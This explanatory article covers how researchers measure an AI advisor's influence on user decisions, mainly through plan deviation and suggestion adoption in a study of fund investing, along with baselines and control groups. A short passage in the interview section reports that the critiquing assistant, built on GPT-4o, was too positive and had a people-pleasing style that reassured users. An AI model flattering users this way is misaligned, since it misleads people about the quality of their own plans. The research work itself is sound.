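# Measuring How Much an AI Advisor Changes a User's Decision: Plan Deviation, Suggestion Adoption and Their Limits

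## What is being measured, and why it needs a stand-in

AI decision support is software that helps a person make a choice but leaves the choice to them. Hospitals, banks and logistics firms use it, and people now put questions about their money, health and careers to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers who study these tools want to know how much a tool influenced its user's final choice, and they commonly measure this with a count. If the AI criticised a plan, they count how often the user departed from that plan. If the AI directly recommended something, they count the final choices that match the recommendation. Both counts are easy to obtain and state, but they only stand in for the tool's influence, which nobody can observe.

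### Two kinds of assistant

Suppose a woman has $10,000 to invest and a list of about thirty funds, each a ready-made collection of company shares. She presses a button, an AI recommends a few funds with reasons, and she reads the list and places her orders. This AI is a *recommending assistant*, meaning it proposes a choice directly, whether or not the user has first given it a plan. The woman may well have had her own ideas before pressing the button, but nobody wrote them down.

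Alternatively, the AI could comment only after she has written down which funds she means to buy and why. It might point out that two of her funds hold mostly the same American technology companies, or that she describes herself as cautious but plans to put half her money into one industry. She reads the comments, decides whether to change her plan, and places her orders as her final choice. An AI used this way is a *critiquing assistant*, which comments on a plan or rationale the user has already stated. Her *initial plan* is the set of choices she recorded before seeing any of its output.

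In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one assistant of each kind for a study of fund investing. They describe the user as reasoning forward from her own thinking towards a solution when she gets a critique, and backward from a given solution when she gets a recommendation. Most of the research concerns recommending assistants. The two kinds can overlap in practice. For example, if only two funds on the list invest in Asia, pointing out that the user's plan has nothing in Asia comes close to recommending one of them.

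For measurement, the important difference is what each session leaves on record. A session with a critiquing assistant leaves the user's initial plan and final choices, so the obvious measure is *plan deviation*, the share of final choices that were not in the initial plan. A session with a recommending assistant may leave no initial plan, only a list of suggestions and a list of purchases, so the obvious measure is *suggestion adoption*, the share of final choices that the AI had suggested.

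### A comparison with a choice nobody sees

*Influence* is the difference between what the user chose with the AI and what the same user would have chosen without it. If F is the set of funds the investor bought with the assistant on, and G is the set she would have bought that same afternoon, with the same news but the assistant off, then influence is the difference between F and G. The trading record shows F, but G can't be observed because she made the decision only once. Asking her to choose again the next day without the AI won't recover G either, since she has already read the advice.

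Plan deviation uses the initial plan as a stand-in for the missing set G, as if she would have ended up buying what she planned. Suggestion adoption compares F with the AI's list and uses no stand-in for G, so it doesn't show how much of that list she would have bought anyway.

Suppose the investor plans to buy a world fund, a European fund, a health-care fund and an energy fund. After the critique, she buys the first three but replaces the energy fund with a fund of small companies. One of her four final choices was not in the plan, so plan deviation is 25%. If a warning about energy prices in the critique changed her mind, G is her original plan and the AI's influence amounts to one fund. But if she would have made the same switch anyway after checking the news again, G is the same as F and the AI had no influence, yet plan deviation is still 25%. Plan deviation can also understate the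 AI's influence. If she was about to drop the energy fund but kept it because the critique praised her plan, plan deviation is zero even though the AI changed what she bought.

Suggestion adoption has the same weakness. Suppose a recommending assistant proposes the world fund, the health-care fund and a Japanese fund, and she buys world, health care, Europe and energy. Two of her four final choices match the suggestions, so adoption is 50%. If she already had those two in mind before the conversation, the assistant may again have had no influence.

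Each count is therefore a *proxy measure*, a countable stand-in for a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Reicherts and colleagues use this term for their two counts and treat them as exploratory. A better design can bring the proxy closer to its target. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) asked people to pick useful columns from an unfamiliar data set and gave one of their five groups no guidance, as a baseline for the other four. When the guidance comes from an AI, such a group is called a *no-AI control*. It shows how people choose on average without guidance, but not what this particular investor would have done.

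### Influence, reliance, trust and appropriate reliance

Influence is easy to confuse with three related ideas, and a measure that suits one of them may be quite wrong for another.

*Reliance* is the observable use of AI advice in reaching a decision, whether or not the advice is good. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling or attitude, borrowing the phrase "the actual action conducted" from earlier work.

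*Trust*, by contrast, is an attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of how another will act. Trust encourages reliance, but the two are only loosely linked, because people also rely on an AI to save time, reduce their work or find out what it can do. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. Narechania and colleagues likewise point out that research on trust depends largely on stated preferences, which need not match the preferences people reveal by acting.

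*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting bad advice is overreliance, and rejecting good advice is underreliance. Identifying either requires a standard for good advice, and many decisions have no agreed standard. Reicherts and colleagues observe that there is generally no objectively right way to compose a portfolio, and Ibrahim and colleagues find the same difficulty in advice about careers and relationships. Researchers can still measure influence, meaning how far an AI changed a user's decision, without knowing whether the change was sensible.

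Trust, reliance, influence and appropriate reliance can all differ within a single decision. Suppose the investor dislikes the recommending assistant but has only ten minutes left in her lunch break, so she presses the button, receives four funds and buys them all. Three are sound choices that she would have reached by herself given another half hour. The fourth is a volatile fund that is unsuitable for a cautious saver, and she would never have picked it. Her trust is low, and a questionnaire would place it near the bottom of its scale. Her reliance is complete because every purchase came from the list, so suggestion adoption is 100%. But the AI changed only one of her four purchases, so its influence on what she bought is 25%. Her reliance was appropriate for the three sound funds and a mistake for the fourth.

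### The judge-advisor procedure

Psychologists were measuring the effect of human advice before AI advice became a field of study, and most later measures are based on their procedure. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" makes the decision and is responsible for it, while an "advisor" only supplies an opinion. In the form that became usual, the judge answers a question alone, receives the advice, and then answers again.

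They invented the procedure to fill a gap in the psychology of the time. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, recounts that research on groups mostly studied equals who decided together, while research on individuals left out interaction. Neither covered the common case of a person who asks others for advice and then decides alone. The procedure also separates the advice from the social contact that normally comes with it. Many later experimenters went further and replaced the live advisor with computer-generated numbers or answers from previous experiments. Using an AI as the advisor was then a small change, and Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge of such studies to around 2020.

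The 1995 experiment covered both of the investor's situations. According to Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, judges chose between two answers to questions drawn from the business press, such as whether 41% of American spending on food goes to supermarkets or to restaurants. Some judges answered, saw the advice and answered again. Others saw the advice before giving any answer. A further group had to answer after seeing the advice but not the question, which rarely happens in practice. The experimenters measured the advice's influence by the share of judges whose final answer matched it. Joaquin reports a share of 88% for judges who saw the advice before answering and 86.5% for those who had already answered, a difference that was not statistically significant.

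Some unknown part of the 88% is agreement that the advice did not cause, so we can't conclude that the advice had nearly total influence over both groups. With two options, a judge who never sees the advice and picks at random will match it half the time, and a judge who knows the subject will match a competent advisor more often than that. A recorded first answer helps to remove this part, because the researcher can then look only at the cases where judge and advisor initially disagreed. The judges who saw the advice straight away gave no first answer, and the investor with the recommending assistant hasn't given one either.

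The sequence of opinion, advice and revision has since become standard. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, describes it as the typical procedure of behavioural research on advice, most of which takes place in laboratories. The review defines advice broadly, as any opinion or information that an advisor shares with a decision maker about a specific problem, so a critique counts as advice too. In the usual experiment, though, the advice is another answer to the question the judge has already answered, and the researcher can check whether the judge moved towards it. A researcher studying a critiquing assistant can still record the user's decision before and after the critique, but often can't make that check, because many critiques don't suggest an answer.

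The procedure is also hard to apply to long conversations with a chatbot, because it requires cleanly separating what the user contributed from what the advisor contributed. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this is seldom possible when each side builds on the other's last message.

### Who wants these numbers

Designers want to measure how much an assistant changes users' decisions so that they can choose between a critic and a recommender, or between two versions of either. An assistant that never changes a decision may be wasting its users' time, and one that changes nearly all of them has nearly replaced its users.

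Researchers and regulators need a measure they can compare across products. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulation of overreliance cannot work without precise metrics for when and where it occurs. They had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found that the number of reports involving overreliance grew as AI spread. But these reports cover harm that somebody noticed and wrote up, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI changes an ordinary decision about a pension or a job offer. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the thin evidence on language models partly to a lack of valid measures. That is fair, but the same lack is also a reason for caution about claiming that the effect is large.

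Other people worry that an AI may end up deciding for its users, who would lose the habit of judging for themselves or drift towards the same choices because they all consult the same few systems. For these people, influence matters even when the advice is excellent. An appropriate-reliance score would not settle their question, since a user could get a perfect score and still have handed over every decision on which the AI was right.

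### Which measure fits which decision

The form of the decision limits which measures researchers can use. When the user picks one answer from several, they can count matches with the advice or, if they recorded the user's first answer, changes towards it. When the answer is a number, counting matches misses users who move only part of the way towards the advice. *Weight of advice* captures this partial movement, and Ibrahim and colleagues single it out as the only traditional measure that extends to such cases. The older measures fit poorly when users choose a set of options, so Narechania and colleagues, whose participants could select as many columns as they liked, adapted them into new ones. The two counts from the beginning of this account are suitable for the investor and her funds.

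| What the user decides | What is on record before the AI's output | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A set of choices, such as funds for a portfolio | An initial plan | Plan deviation: the share of final choices that were not in the plan |
| A set of choices, where the AI names items | Nothing needed | Suggestion adoption: the share of final choices that the AI had suggested |
| One choice among several, such as a diagnosis | Nothing needed | Agreement fraction: the share of all decisions in which the final choice equals the AI's advice |
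| One choice among several | A first answer | Switch fraction: among decisions where user and AI first disagreed, the share in which the user changed to the AI's answer |
| A number, such as the price of a house | A first estimate | Weight of advice: how far the user moved from the first estimate towards the AI's figure |

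## A study that used both measures: choosing funds with two AI assistants

In a study presented at CHI 2025, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, Reicherts and colleagues put 21 people in roughly the position of the investor described above. Each participant did the same kind of task with two assistants. The researchers measured plan deviation for the critiquing assistant and suggestion adoption for the recommending one. The published figures are detailed enough for a reader to redo the arithmetic.

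### The task and the two assistants

Participants used a simulated trading website to build a portfolio from 31 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares are traded on a stock exchange. They invested on behalf of a fictional 40-year-old who had a stable job, was generally cautious, planned to invest for about ten years, and wanted to spread the money across different regions and industries.

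Participants traded in three rounds, set in August 2024, August 2026 and August 2028. They received $10,000 in each round and could reinvest the proceeds of any sales. Each round included a short news article about the economy. Reicherts and colleagues based the 2024 round on real market data but invented the news and prices for the later rounds, so that nobody could trade on memories of how markets had actually moved.

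The 2024 round had no AI and was meant to let participants get to know the website and the funds. They used one assistant in 2026 and the other in 2028, in random order. Eleven people started with the recommending assistant and ten with the critiquing assistant.

The recommending assistant, *RecommendAI*, had a single button. When a participant pressed it, the assistant proposed a portfolio of two to four funds, gave a reason for each and indicated which should receive the most money. For example, it proposed four funds to one participant: a fund he already owned that held large American companies, a European fund, a clean-energy fund and a global fund chosen for its low volatility.

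Participants using the critiquing assistant, *ExtendAI*, typed the trades they intended to make and their reasons into a text box, and the assistant returned the same text with comments inserted. One man wrote that he wanted to put $2,000 into a technology fund because of the AI boom. ExtendAI added that the fund was heavily concentrated in a few large companies and that he might balance it with other sectors or regions. Reicherts and colleagues instructed the model to focus on factors to consider and to avoid recommending particular funds, but it occasionally named one as a possible alternative.

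Participants had to consult each assistant exactly once per round before the website let them trade. They therefore could not ignore the AI altogether, which people often do in ordinary life.

Both assistants ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it plans to end developers' access to the remaining versions on 14 January 2027. The study's percentages describe only GPT-4o, and a newer model with the same instructions might write sharper critiques or more persuasive recommendations. The method doesn't depend on the model, though, so anyone can run the same three rounds with a current one and count the trades in the same way.

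The participants were not typical savers. Reicherts and colleagues first looked for people with ETF experience on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Four out of five recruits could not answer simple questions about their own investing well enough, so the researchers turned to mailing lists and personal contacts. Of the final 21 participants, 18 had invested in ETFs, for an average of about four and a half years. Sixteen were men, the average age was 30, and many worked in software or research. People who knew less about investing might have relied on the assistants more.

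### Calculating the two percentages

Reicherts and colleagues calculated the two percentages as follows:

$$\text{Plan deviation (ExtendAI)} = \frac{\text{trades outside the initial plan}}{\text{all trades made}} = \frac{1.2}{5.2} = 23.08\%$$

$$\text{Suggestion adoption (RecommendAI)} = \frac{\text{trades the AI suggested}}{\text{all trades made}} = \frac{2.7}{6} = 45.00\%$$

RecommendAI's percentage is about twice ExtendAI's, but the two cannot be ranked to show which assistant had more influence, because one counts departures from the user's own plan and the other counts matches with the AI's list.

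The two decimal places also suggest more precision than the data contain. Elsewhere in the paper, the average number of trades is 5.19 with ExtendAI and 5.95 with RecommendAI, which for 21 people means totals of 109 and 125. An average of 1.2 unplanned trades means 25 or 26 in total, so the unrounded plan deviation is either 22.9% or 23.9%. An average of 2.7 suggested trades means 56 or 57 in total, so the unrounded adoption is either 44.8% or 45.6%. One trade by one participant changes either figure by almost a percentage point, so the data support only "about 23%" and "about 45%".

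A less obvious problem is that both figures are ratios of averages. Reicherts and colleagues averaged the unplanned trades over all participants, averaged the total trades over all participants, and divided one by the other. They could instead have worked out a percentage for each participant and averaged those. The two methods can give quite different answers, as two invented participants show:

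| | Trades made | Trades outside the plan | Plan deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Average of the two percentages | | | 30% |
| Ratio of the two averages | 6 | 1 | 16.7% |

Anna makes five times as many trades as Ben, so she has five times his weight in the ratio of averages, which moves the result closer to her 10%. If her percentage had been higher than Ben's, the ratio of averages would have been higher than the average of the percentages.

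Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a new crown indicator*, analyse the same choice in a different field, the comparison of research groups by how often other scientists cite them. They show algebraically that a ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios, in which each ratio has a weight proportional to its denominator. For trades, if participant *i* made *t<sub>i</sub>* trades, of which *d<sub>i</sub>* were outside the plan, then

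$$\frac{\sum d_i}{\sum t_i} = \sum \frac{t_i}{\sum t_j} \times \frac{d_i}{t_i}$$

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. In one of their invented examples, a research group beats its rival by 1.67 to 1.53 with a ratio of averages but loses by 1.50 to 1.70 with an average of ratios. They prefer the average of ratios for citations but say it is not always correct. For example, income per head in the European Union should be total income divided by total population, because averaging the national figures would give Malta the same weight as Germany.

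In the investment study, the ratio of averages gives the share of all trades that were unplanned. The average of individual percentages shows how far a typical participant departed from the plan, which is closer to what a researcher interested in influence on people wants to know. The number of trades varied a good deal between participants, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 2.40 for ExtendAI and 3.46 for RecommendAI. The two methods could therefore give noticeably different results, but without each person's counts we can't say how different or which would be higher.

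Plan deviation also depends on how completely participants wrote down their plans. ExtendAI accepted any text that named at least two funds with reasons. Suppose someone intended to make five trades, typed in two and then made all five. Three would count as departures from the plan, a deviation of 60%, although she had not changed her mind. One participant said in his interview that with one big text box he had to keep checking whether he had mentioned all his trades. Another suggested letting users enter provisional trades on the website and add a line of reasoning to each. He wanted to save typing, but his version would also have given the researchers a complete list to compare with the final trades. Such a list matters even more for finer scoring methods that account for dropped funds and altered amounts.

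In this study, suggestion adoption could understate how closely participants followed RecommendAI's advice, because RecommendAI proposed so few funds. A participant who bought all four funds on a list and made two other trades would score 67%, despite following every recommendation.

Reicherts and colleagues make only modest claims about these exploratory proxies. They reported descriptive statistics, such as averages and spreads, but ran no significance tests, which would have estimated how likely chance alone was to produce differences at least as large as those they observed. They also acknowledge that good performance was hard to define because no portfolio was objectively correct.

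### The counts beside the other results

The trading website recorded more than the trades, and participants answered questionnaires after each round. These results help with interpreting the two percentages.

| | No AI (2024 round) | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds inspected, out of 31 | 28.86 | 19.67 | 12.86 |
| Minutes spent | 17.99 | 17.46 | 8.56 |
| Trades made | – | 5.19 | 5.95 |
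| Increase in number of countries held (standard deviation) | – | 3.00 (5.93) | 2.33 (4.25) |
| Felt confident in the decision | 62% | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the outcome | – | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred this assistant | – | 10 people | 11 people |

"Inspected" means that the participant clicked on a fund to see its details. The drop from almost 29 funds without AI to 13 with RecommendAI is hard to attribute to the assistant alone, because the round without AI always came first. Participants had already looked through nearly the whole list by the time they used an assistant, so they had less reason to do so again. The difference between the two assistants is better evidence, because their order was random. People looked at about seven fewer funds with RecommendAI than with the other assistant, which fits the idea that a ready-made list narrows the search. Suggestion adoption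 doesn't capture this effect, because it counts only the funds people bought.

Participants also spent about nine minutes less with RecommendAI. Writing the plan for ExtendAI took 8.38 minutes on average, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Once the AI's output appeared, participants began trading after 1.75 minutes with ExtendAI and 2.08 minutes with RecommendAI. ExtendAI users therefore spent much longer writing a plan than reconsidering it before their first trade, which may be one reason why more than three quarters of the trades followed the plan.

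Reicherts and colleagues conclude that both assistants helped people to diversify and that ExtendAI was slightly more effective, especially across regions. The evidence for this is weak. Portfolios gained an average of 3.00 countries with ExtendAI and 2.33 with RecommendAI, but the standard deviations are several times larger than the difference between the assistants. The deviation from an equal split of money across countries also fell more with ExtendAI, by an average of 0.732 against 0.369 with RecommendAI. Across industries, it fell more with RecommendAI, by 0.349 against 0.275. In all of these comparisons, the standard deviation is larger than the average.

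Some of the diversification might also have happened without any AI. Participants received another $10,000 in each round, and the average portfolio grew from 5.48 funds in 2024 to 7.48 in 2026 and 8.86 in 2028. People with new money to invest often buy new funds, which often add new countries to their portfolios. No participants traded without an assistant in the later rounds, so there is nothing to compare these gains with.

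Similar caution applies to the number of trades. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) look back on what they call a "first exploratory study" and note that participants using ExtendAI achieved slightly better diversification with fewer trades. They take this as a sign that people understood how to improve their plans in a targeted way, whereas people using RecommendAI tended to review each recommendation separately. This may be right, and the interviews give it some support, but the difference in trades is about three quarters of a trade per person, which is small compared with the variation between participants.

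The two assistants differed more clearly in the questionnaires. With RecommendAI, 18 of the 21 participants felt confident in their decisions, but only nine were satisfied once they saw how their portfolios had performed over the next two years. With ExtendAI, 14 felt confident and 14 were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the gap for RecommendAI could be a form of overreliance. Alternatively, they suggest, people may have felt less ownership of decisions made with RecommendAI, and so were content when things went well and blamed the AI when they did not.

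Both explanations are uncertain, because satisfaction depended partly on luck. The researchers had made up the prices, and participants judged a ten-year portfolio by its first two years. The assistants' instructions concerned diversification and long-term prospects, so a sensible recommendation could easily look bad that early. Still, the result is a reason to treat the 45% with caution, because participants adopted many of RecommendAI's suggestions and felt confident doing so, yet more than half were not satisfied with the outcome.

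Participants' own accounts of the assistants don't fully match the counts either. Nineteen said they had considered ExtendAI's input and 17 found it helpful, although fewer than a quarter of the trades departed from the written plans. For RecommendAI, the numbers were 17 and 15. More participants reported new insights from RecommendAI (14) than from ExtendAI (11). People evidently considered ExtendAI's comments more often than they changed their choice of funds because of them.

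Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Reicherts and colleagues attribute this split to two groups of users, one that welcomes ready-made recommendations and one that wants to stay as involved as possible. Their table of participants suggests that the order of use may also have mattered. Seven of the ten people who used ExtendAI first preferred it, and eight of the eleven who used RecommendAI first preferred that, so 15 of the 21 preferred the assistant they used first. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of an order effect. Any such effect could also have influenced the two counts, and the published percentages combine both orders.

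### What participants said about their choices

After the last round, the researchers interviewed each participant about how the assistants had affected their decisions. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average and pointed to several reasons why someone might stick to a plan or follow a suggestion.

Many people who had worked out a detailed plan kept to it. One participant, a research assistant, said that anyone who strongly believes in a plan treats criticism of it as noise. Looking back, he thought the comments might not have been noise, but said that "you just want to believe in your belief". Others had such well-developed plans that ExtendAI found little to improve. Plan deviation could therefore be zero either because participants dismissed the advice or because they received hardly any.

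Participants also often read ExtendAI's feedback as confirmation, and plan deviation does not measure the effects of this. One said the feedback reassured him that he had the right thoughts and made him more confident about investing. Another admitted looking for sentences that supported his strategy. A third worried that such approval would make her overconfident.

The model may have contributed to this. Some participants found ExtendAI too positive, which Reicherts and colleagues attribute to the general behaviour of GPT-4o, and they propose instructing a future version to be more critical. GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The plan deviation of 23% may therefore reflect the model's flattering style as much as the effect of critiques in general. A harsher model could produce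 a higher figure with the same users and plans, or it could annoy the users and lead them to ignore it.

Some people rejected the advice because they were using the news articles to predict which funds would rise in the short term, while the assistants had instructions to consider only diversification and long-term potential. These participants often found ExtendAI's comments too general. They also ignored recommendations from RecommendAI that seemed to contradict the news. One man, for example, ignored a recommendation for a fund of large American companies because he thought the market was falling. A low count here reflects a disagreement about the goal, and better-written advice would not necessarily have raised it.

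Suggestion adoption covers an equally mixed set of cases. A physician said he had thought of most of RecommendAI's recommendations before he saw them, so they confirmed his own reasoning. A student said he had followed the recommendations to some extent without thinking too much about them. Suggestion adoption counts both men's purchases the same way.

ExtendAI helped most when people had not yet made up their minds. A doctoral student was considering two biotechnology-related funds and meant to buy only one. ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses and suggested diversifying, which he had not thought of. A software engineer who was unsure about investing in three emerging sectors said the feedback clarified something she already had in mind. It is hard to say how much of her decision came from the AI, and she may not have known herself.

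Based on these interviews, Zhang and Reicherts suggest that designers offer help when the user has a rough idea but is still weighing the arguments. Late feedback is difficult to use because people have already "settled" on what they will do, while an early recommendation may anchor them and discourage independent thought.

Following this advice would make influence harder to measure. A user who records a rough plan after three minutes will probably depart from it more than one who has spent eight minutes writing, even if the AI's comments are identical. Some of the additional changes would come from the AI, and some from thinking the user had not yet done. Both would raise plan deviation, and the researcher could not separate them without knowing how much people revise a rough plan when no AI comments on it.

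## Establishing what the user would have chosen without the AI

Researchers can estimate what the investor would have bought without the assistant by asking her for a plan before she sees any AI output. They can also give the same decisions to other people who get no AI, or ask those people to write a plan and then let them revise it on their own. When users see the advice from the start, researchers can sometimes use a statistical model to infer their unaided choices from other data. These baselines have different faults, and the choice of baseline can change how influential the same assistant appears.

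### Asking the user first

In a *two-stage* procedure, the user records an answer, sees the AI's output and answers again. In a *one-stage* procedure, the AI's output is on the screen from the start and the user answers once. Some researchers call these procedures sequential and concurrent.

The two-stage procedure is the judge-advisor sequence with an AI as the advisor. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read the AI's prediction and explanation, showed they had read it by picking out the features the AI had highlighted, and gave a final prediction and confidence rating. Radiologists followed the same procedure in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), where they looked for prostate cancer in 75 cases and made their own diagnosis of each before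 they saw the AI's prediction and finalised their decision.

The main advantage of this procedure is that the baseline comes from the same person, on the same case, a few minutes earlier. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, point out that it distinguishes people who switched to the AI's answer from those who already agreed with it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's earlier prediction in its assumptions about reliance. Without that prediction, researchers can't calculate how well the person and the AI could have done by combining their information.

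An assistant that critiques a user's answer has to collect that answer first, and the answer can also serve as the baseline. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort news items into business, entertainment and politics with an AI in one of three roles. The "Devil's Advocate" argued against whatever the participant had chosen, even when the underlying model agreed with the choice. Participants with the ordinary recommender also had to answer first, so all the groups had the same kind of baseline. Reicherts and colleagues could also have asked for a plan before showing recommendations, but their participants would then have lost much of the time a recommender saves.

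### How a stated plan affects the decision

Asking for a plan may change the decision that follows it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet health-care company. Each examined 40 dog X-rays and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight gave provisional answers before seeing it.

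When the AI flagged a finding, the one-stage group reported it 71% of the time and the two-stage group, who answered first, reported it 65% of the time. The two-stage group resisted good advice as well as bad. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, they were more accurate than the one-stage group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These results come from 19 people, and the difference between 71% and 65% would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

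The study also shows why it is useful to record a first answer. Final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-stage group and 89% in the two-stage group, but most of this agreement could have occurred without any influence from the AI. The AI flagged only 11% of the findings, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have matched it 89% of the time. The eight people in the two-stage group changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, 65 of them towards the AI. Their agreement with the AI before they saw its output must therefore have been only about half a percentage point below the final 89%.

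Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists revised so little because reopening a finished analysis takes effort and people are generally reluctant to reverse a decision. Those who had answered first often spent little time on the AI's output and called it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the one-stage group. Some ExtendAI users also defended the plans they had written. A two-stage study may therefore understate how much the same tool would influence people who consult it straight away, because its participants have already committed to a view.

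*Anchoring* is the pull of whatever answer comes first. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models AI-assisted decisions and includes anchoring on the AI only when the user sees its recommendation before judging for herself. This is reasonable, but a user who writes down her own answer first can anchor on that instead. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who saw two AI recommendations still gave roughly a third of the weight to their own initial forecast. They may have been anchored on that forecast or had good reason to trust what they knew.

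Stating a plan may also make users think more than they otherwise would have. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that making people deliberate before they see a recommendation could reduce overreliance but might increase underreliance. The amount of extra thought depends on the task. ExtendAI's users spent more than eight minutes writing, whereas the radiologists who answered first averaged 191 seconds per image and the other group averaged 189.

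Other comparisons of the two procedures have given mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with non-specialists. Asking first slightly improved predictive performance in one and reduced reliance on wrong advice in another, while the third detected no anchoring. Tejeda and colleagues ran both procedures on a picture-classification task, with three AI models of different quality. People's accuracy with the AI's help was 57%, 62% and 68% in the one-stage version and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-stage version, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference. The AI's influence could still differ between the versions, because people can follow more good advice and more bad advice and end up with the same score. Researchers therefore can't correct a two-stage result by subtracting a standard amount for the effect of asking.

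Plans also differ in detail, depending on how much preparation went into them. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) varied this preparation in a fact-checking experiment. All four groups worked on the task before the AI's advice appeared, but two of them had to follow the same steps as the AI and check the documents it had retrieved.

### Giving the same decisions to people without AI

In a study with a no-AI control, the researcher randomly assigns participants to decide with or without the assistant, gives everyone the same cases and compares the final choices. The people who use the assistant don't have to state a plan first. This design suits an assistant that makes recommendations, because users can request and read them as they would at home, but it yields only group averages.

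Personalized advice complicates the comparison. RecommendAI took into account what each participant already owned, so different people received different lists. One solution is to run the assistant for the control group too and save its suggestions without showing them. Suppose that 20% of the control group's purchases match these hidden lists, while 45% of the other group's purchases match the lists they saw. Shared taste and coincidence would account for a match rate of about 20%, and showing the lists would have added 25 percentage points.

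A "control" or "baseline" group may still have received AI advice, so readers need to check what each group was given. In Srivastava and Feigh (2024), *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, the baseline group received neither explanations nor background information but still worked with the AI recommender. The control group in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* also saw AI advice. Comparisons with such groups can measure what an explanation adds to advice, but not what the advice adds to an unaided decision. All six groups in the study by Ma and colleagues also worked with AI.

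The control group must also be free to choose nothing. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who had no money at stake withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. If the researcher makes the control group pick an answer, the data won't show this effect. Some people who would have stayed undecided will happen to pick the AI's answer, and the researcher will count them as uninfluenced by the AI.

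Some researchers have the same people decide both with and without AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed several data sets of this kind. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 filmed growths in the bowel without diagnostic advice, and again with it at least two weeks later. The gap makes the first answers harder to remember, but it also lets ordinary inconsistency look like the AI's influence. For example, a doctor who ignores the AI completely might call a certain borderline growth an adenoma, a potentially precancerous type, on seven viewings out of ten. If she says "adenoma" in the first session and the AI's answer is "non-adenoma", there is a 30% chance that she will appear to switch to the AI's answer in the second.

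### Measuring second thoughts

The problem in the doctor's example arises in any decision with two options, because once a person has disagreed with the AI, any change of mind is a switch to the AI's answer, whatever caused it. A two-stage procedure has the same problem, although people presumably waver less over a few minutes than over two weeks.

A study can estimate what users would have chosen without the AI by including a control group that states a plan, receives no AI output and then makes a final choice. Suppose investors in such a group typed their plans into ExtendAI's text box, saw no comments and still departed from the plan in 10% of their trades. Reicherts and colleagues found 23% with the AI's critique, so the critique would have raised plan deviation by 13 percentage points. Their study had no such group, so the critique's true effect could be anywhere from almost none of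 the 23 points to most of them.

Even the 13 points would be a net effect, because a critique can prompt some changes and prevent others, and comparing the two groups would not separate these effects.

The group without the AI should wait between plan and purchase for about as long as the other group spends reading the AI's critique, so that both have the same time for second thoughts. The researcher also has to decide whether to ask the group without the AI to look at the plan again. If they aren't asked, their changes show how much people revise spontaneously. Asking them shows how much people revise after any prompt to reconsider, and the comparison then isolates what the AI's comments add. This second version would be particularly informative for the Devil's Advocate, since being told that one might be wrong is a reason to reconsider even if the arguments are poor.

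For a recommending assistant, a researcher with enough participants can use four groups: plan and AI, plan without AI, AI without a plan, and neither. Comparing the last two shows the assistant's effect under ordinary conditions, and comparing the first two shows its effect on people who have stated a plan. The difference between these effects estimates how much asking for a plan changed the assistant's influence. A critiquing assistant needs a plan to respond to, so only the first two groups are possible.

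### Calculating acceptance from a control group

Researchers can also use a control group to estimate how often people give up their own answer for the AI's. Berger and colleagues needed this estimate to compare ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person makes the decision when the two disagree. Six of their ten data sets contained decisions by the same people without and with the AI's advice. The other four came from studies with separate groups for decisions with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred the acceptance rate case by case.

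Suppose the AI labels a hotel review as fake. Among people without AI, 40% disagree with that label, and among people who see the AI's label, 28% disagree. If *c* is the share of the control group that disagrees and *a* the share of the advised group, then

$$\text{inferred acceptance} = \frac{c-a}{c} = \frac{40-28}{40} = 30\%$$

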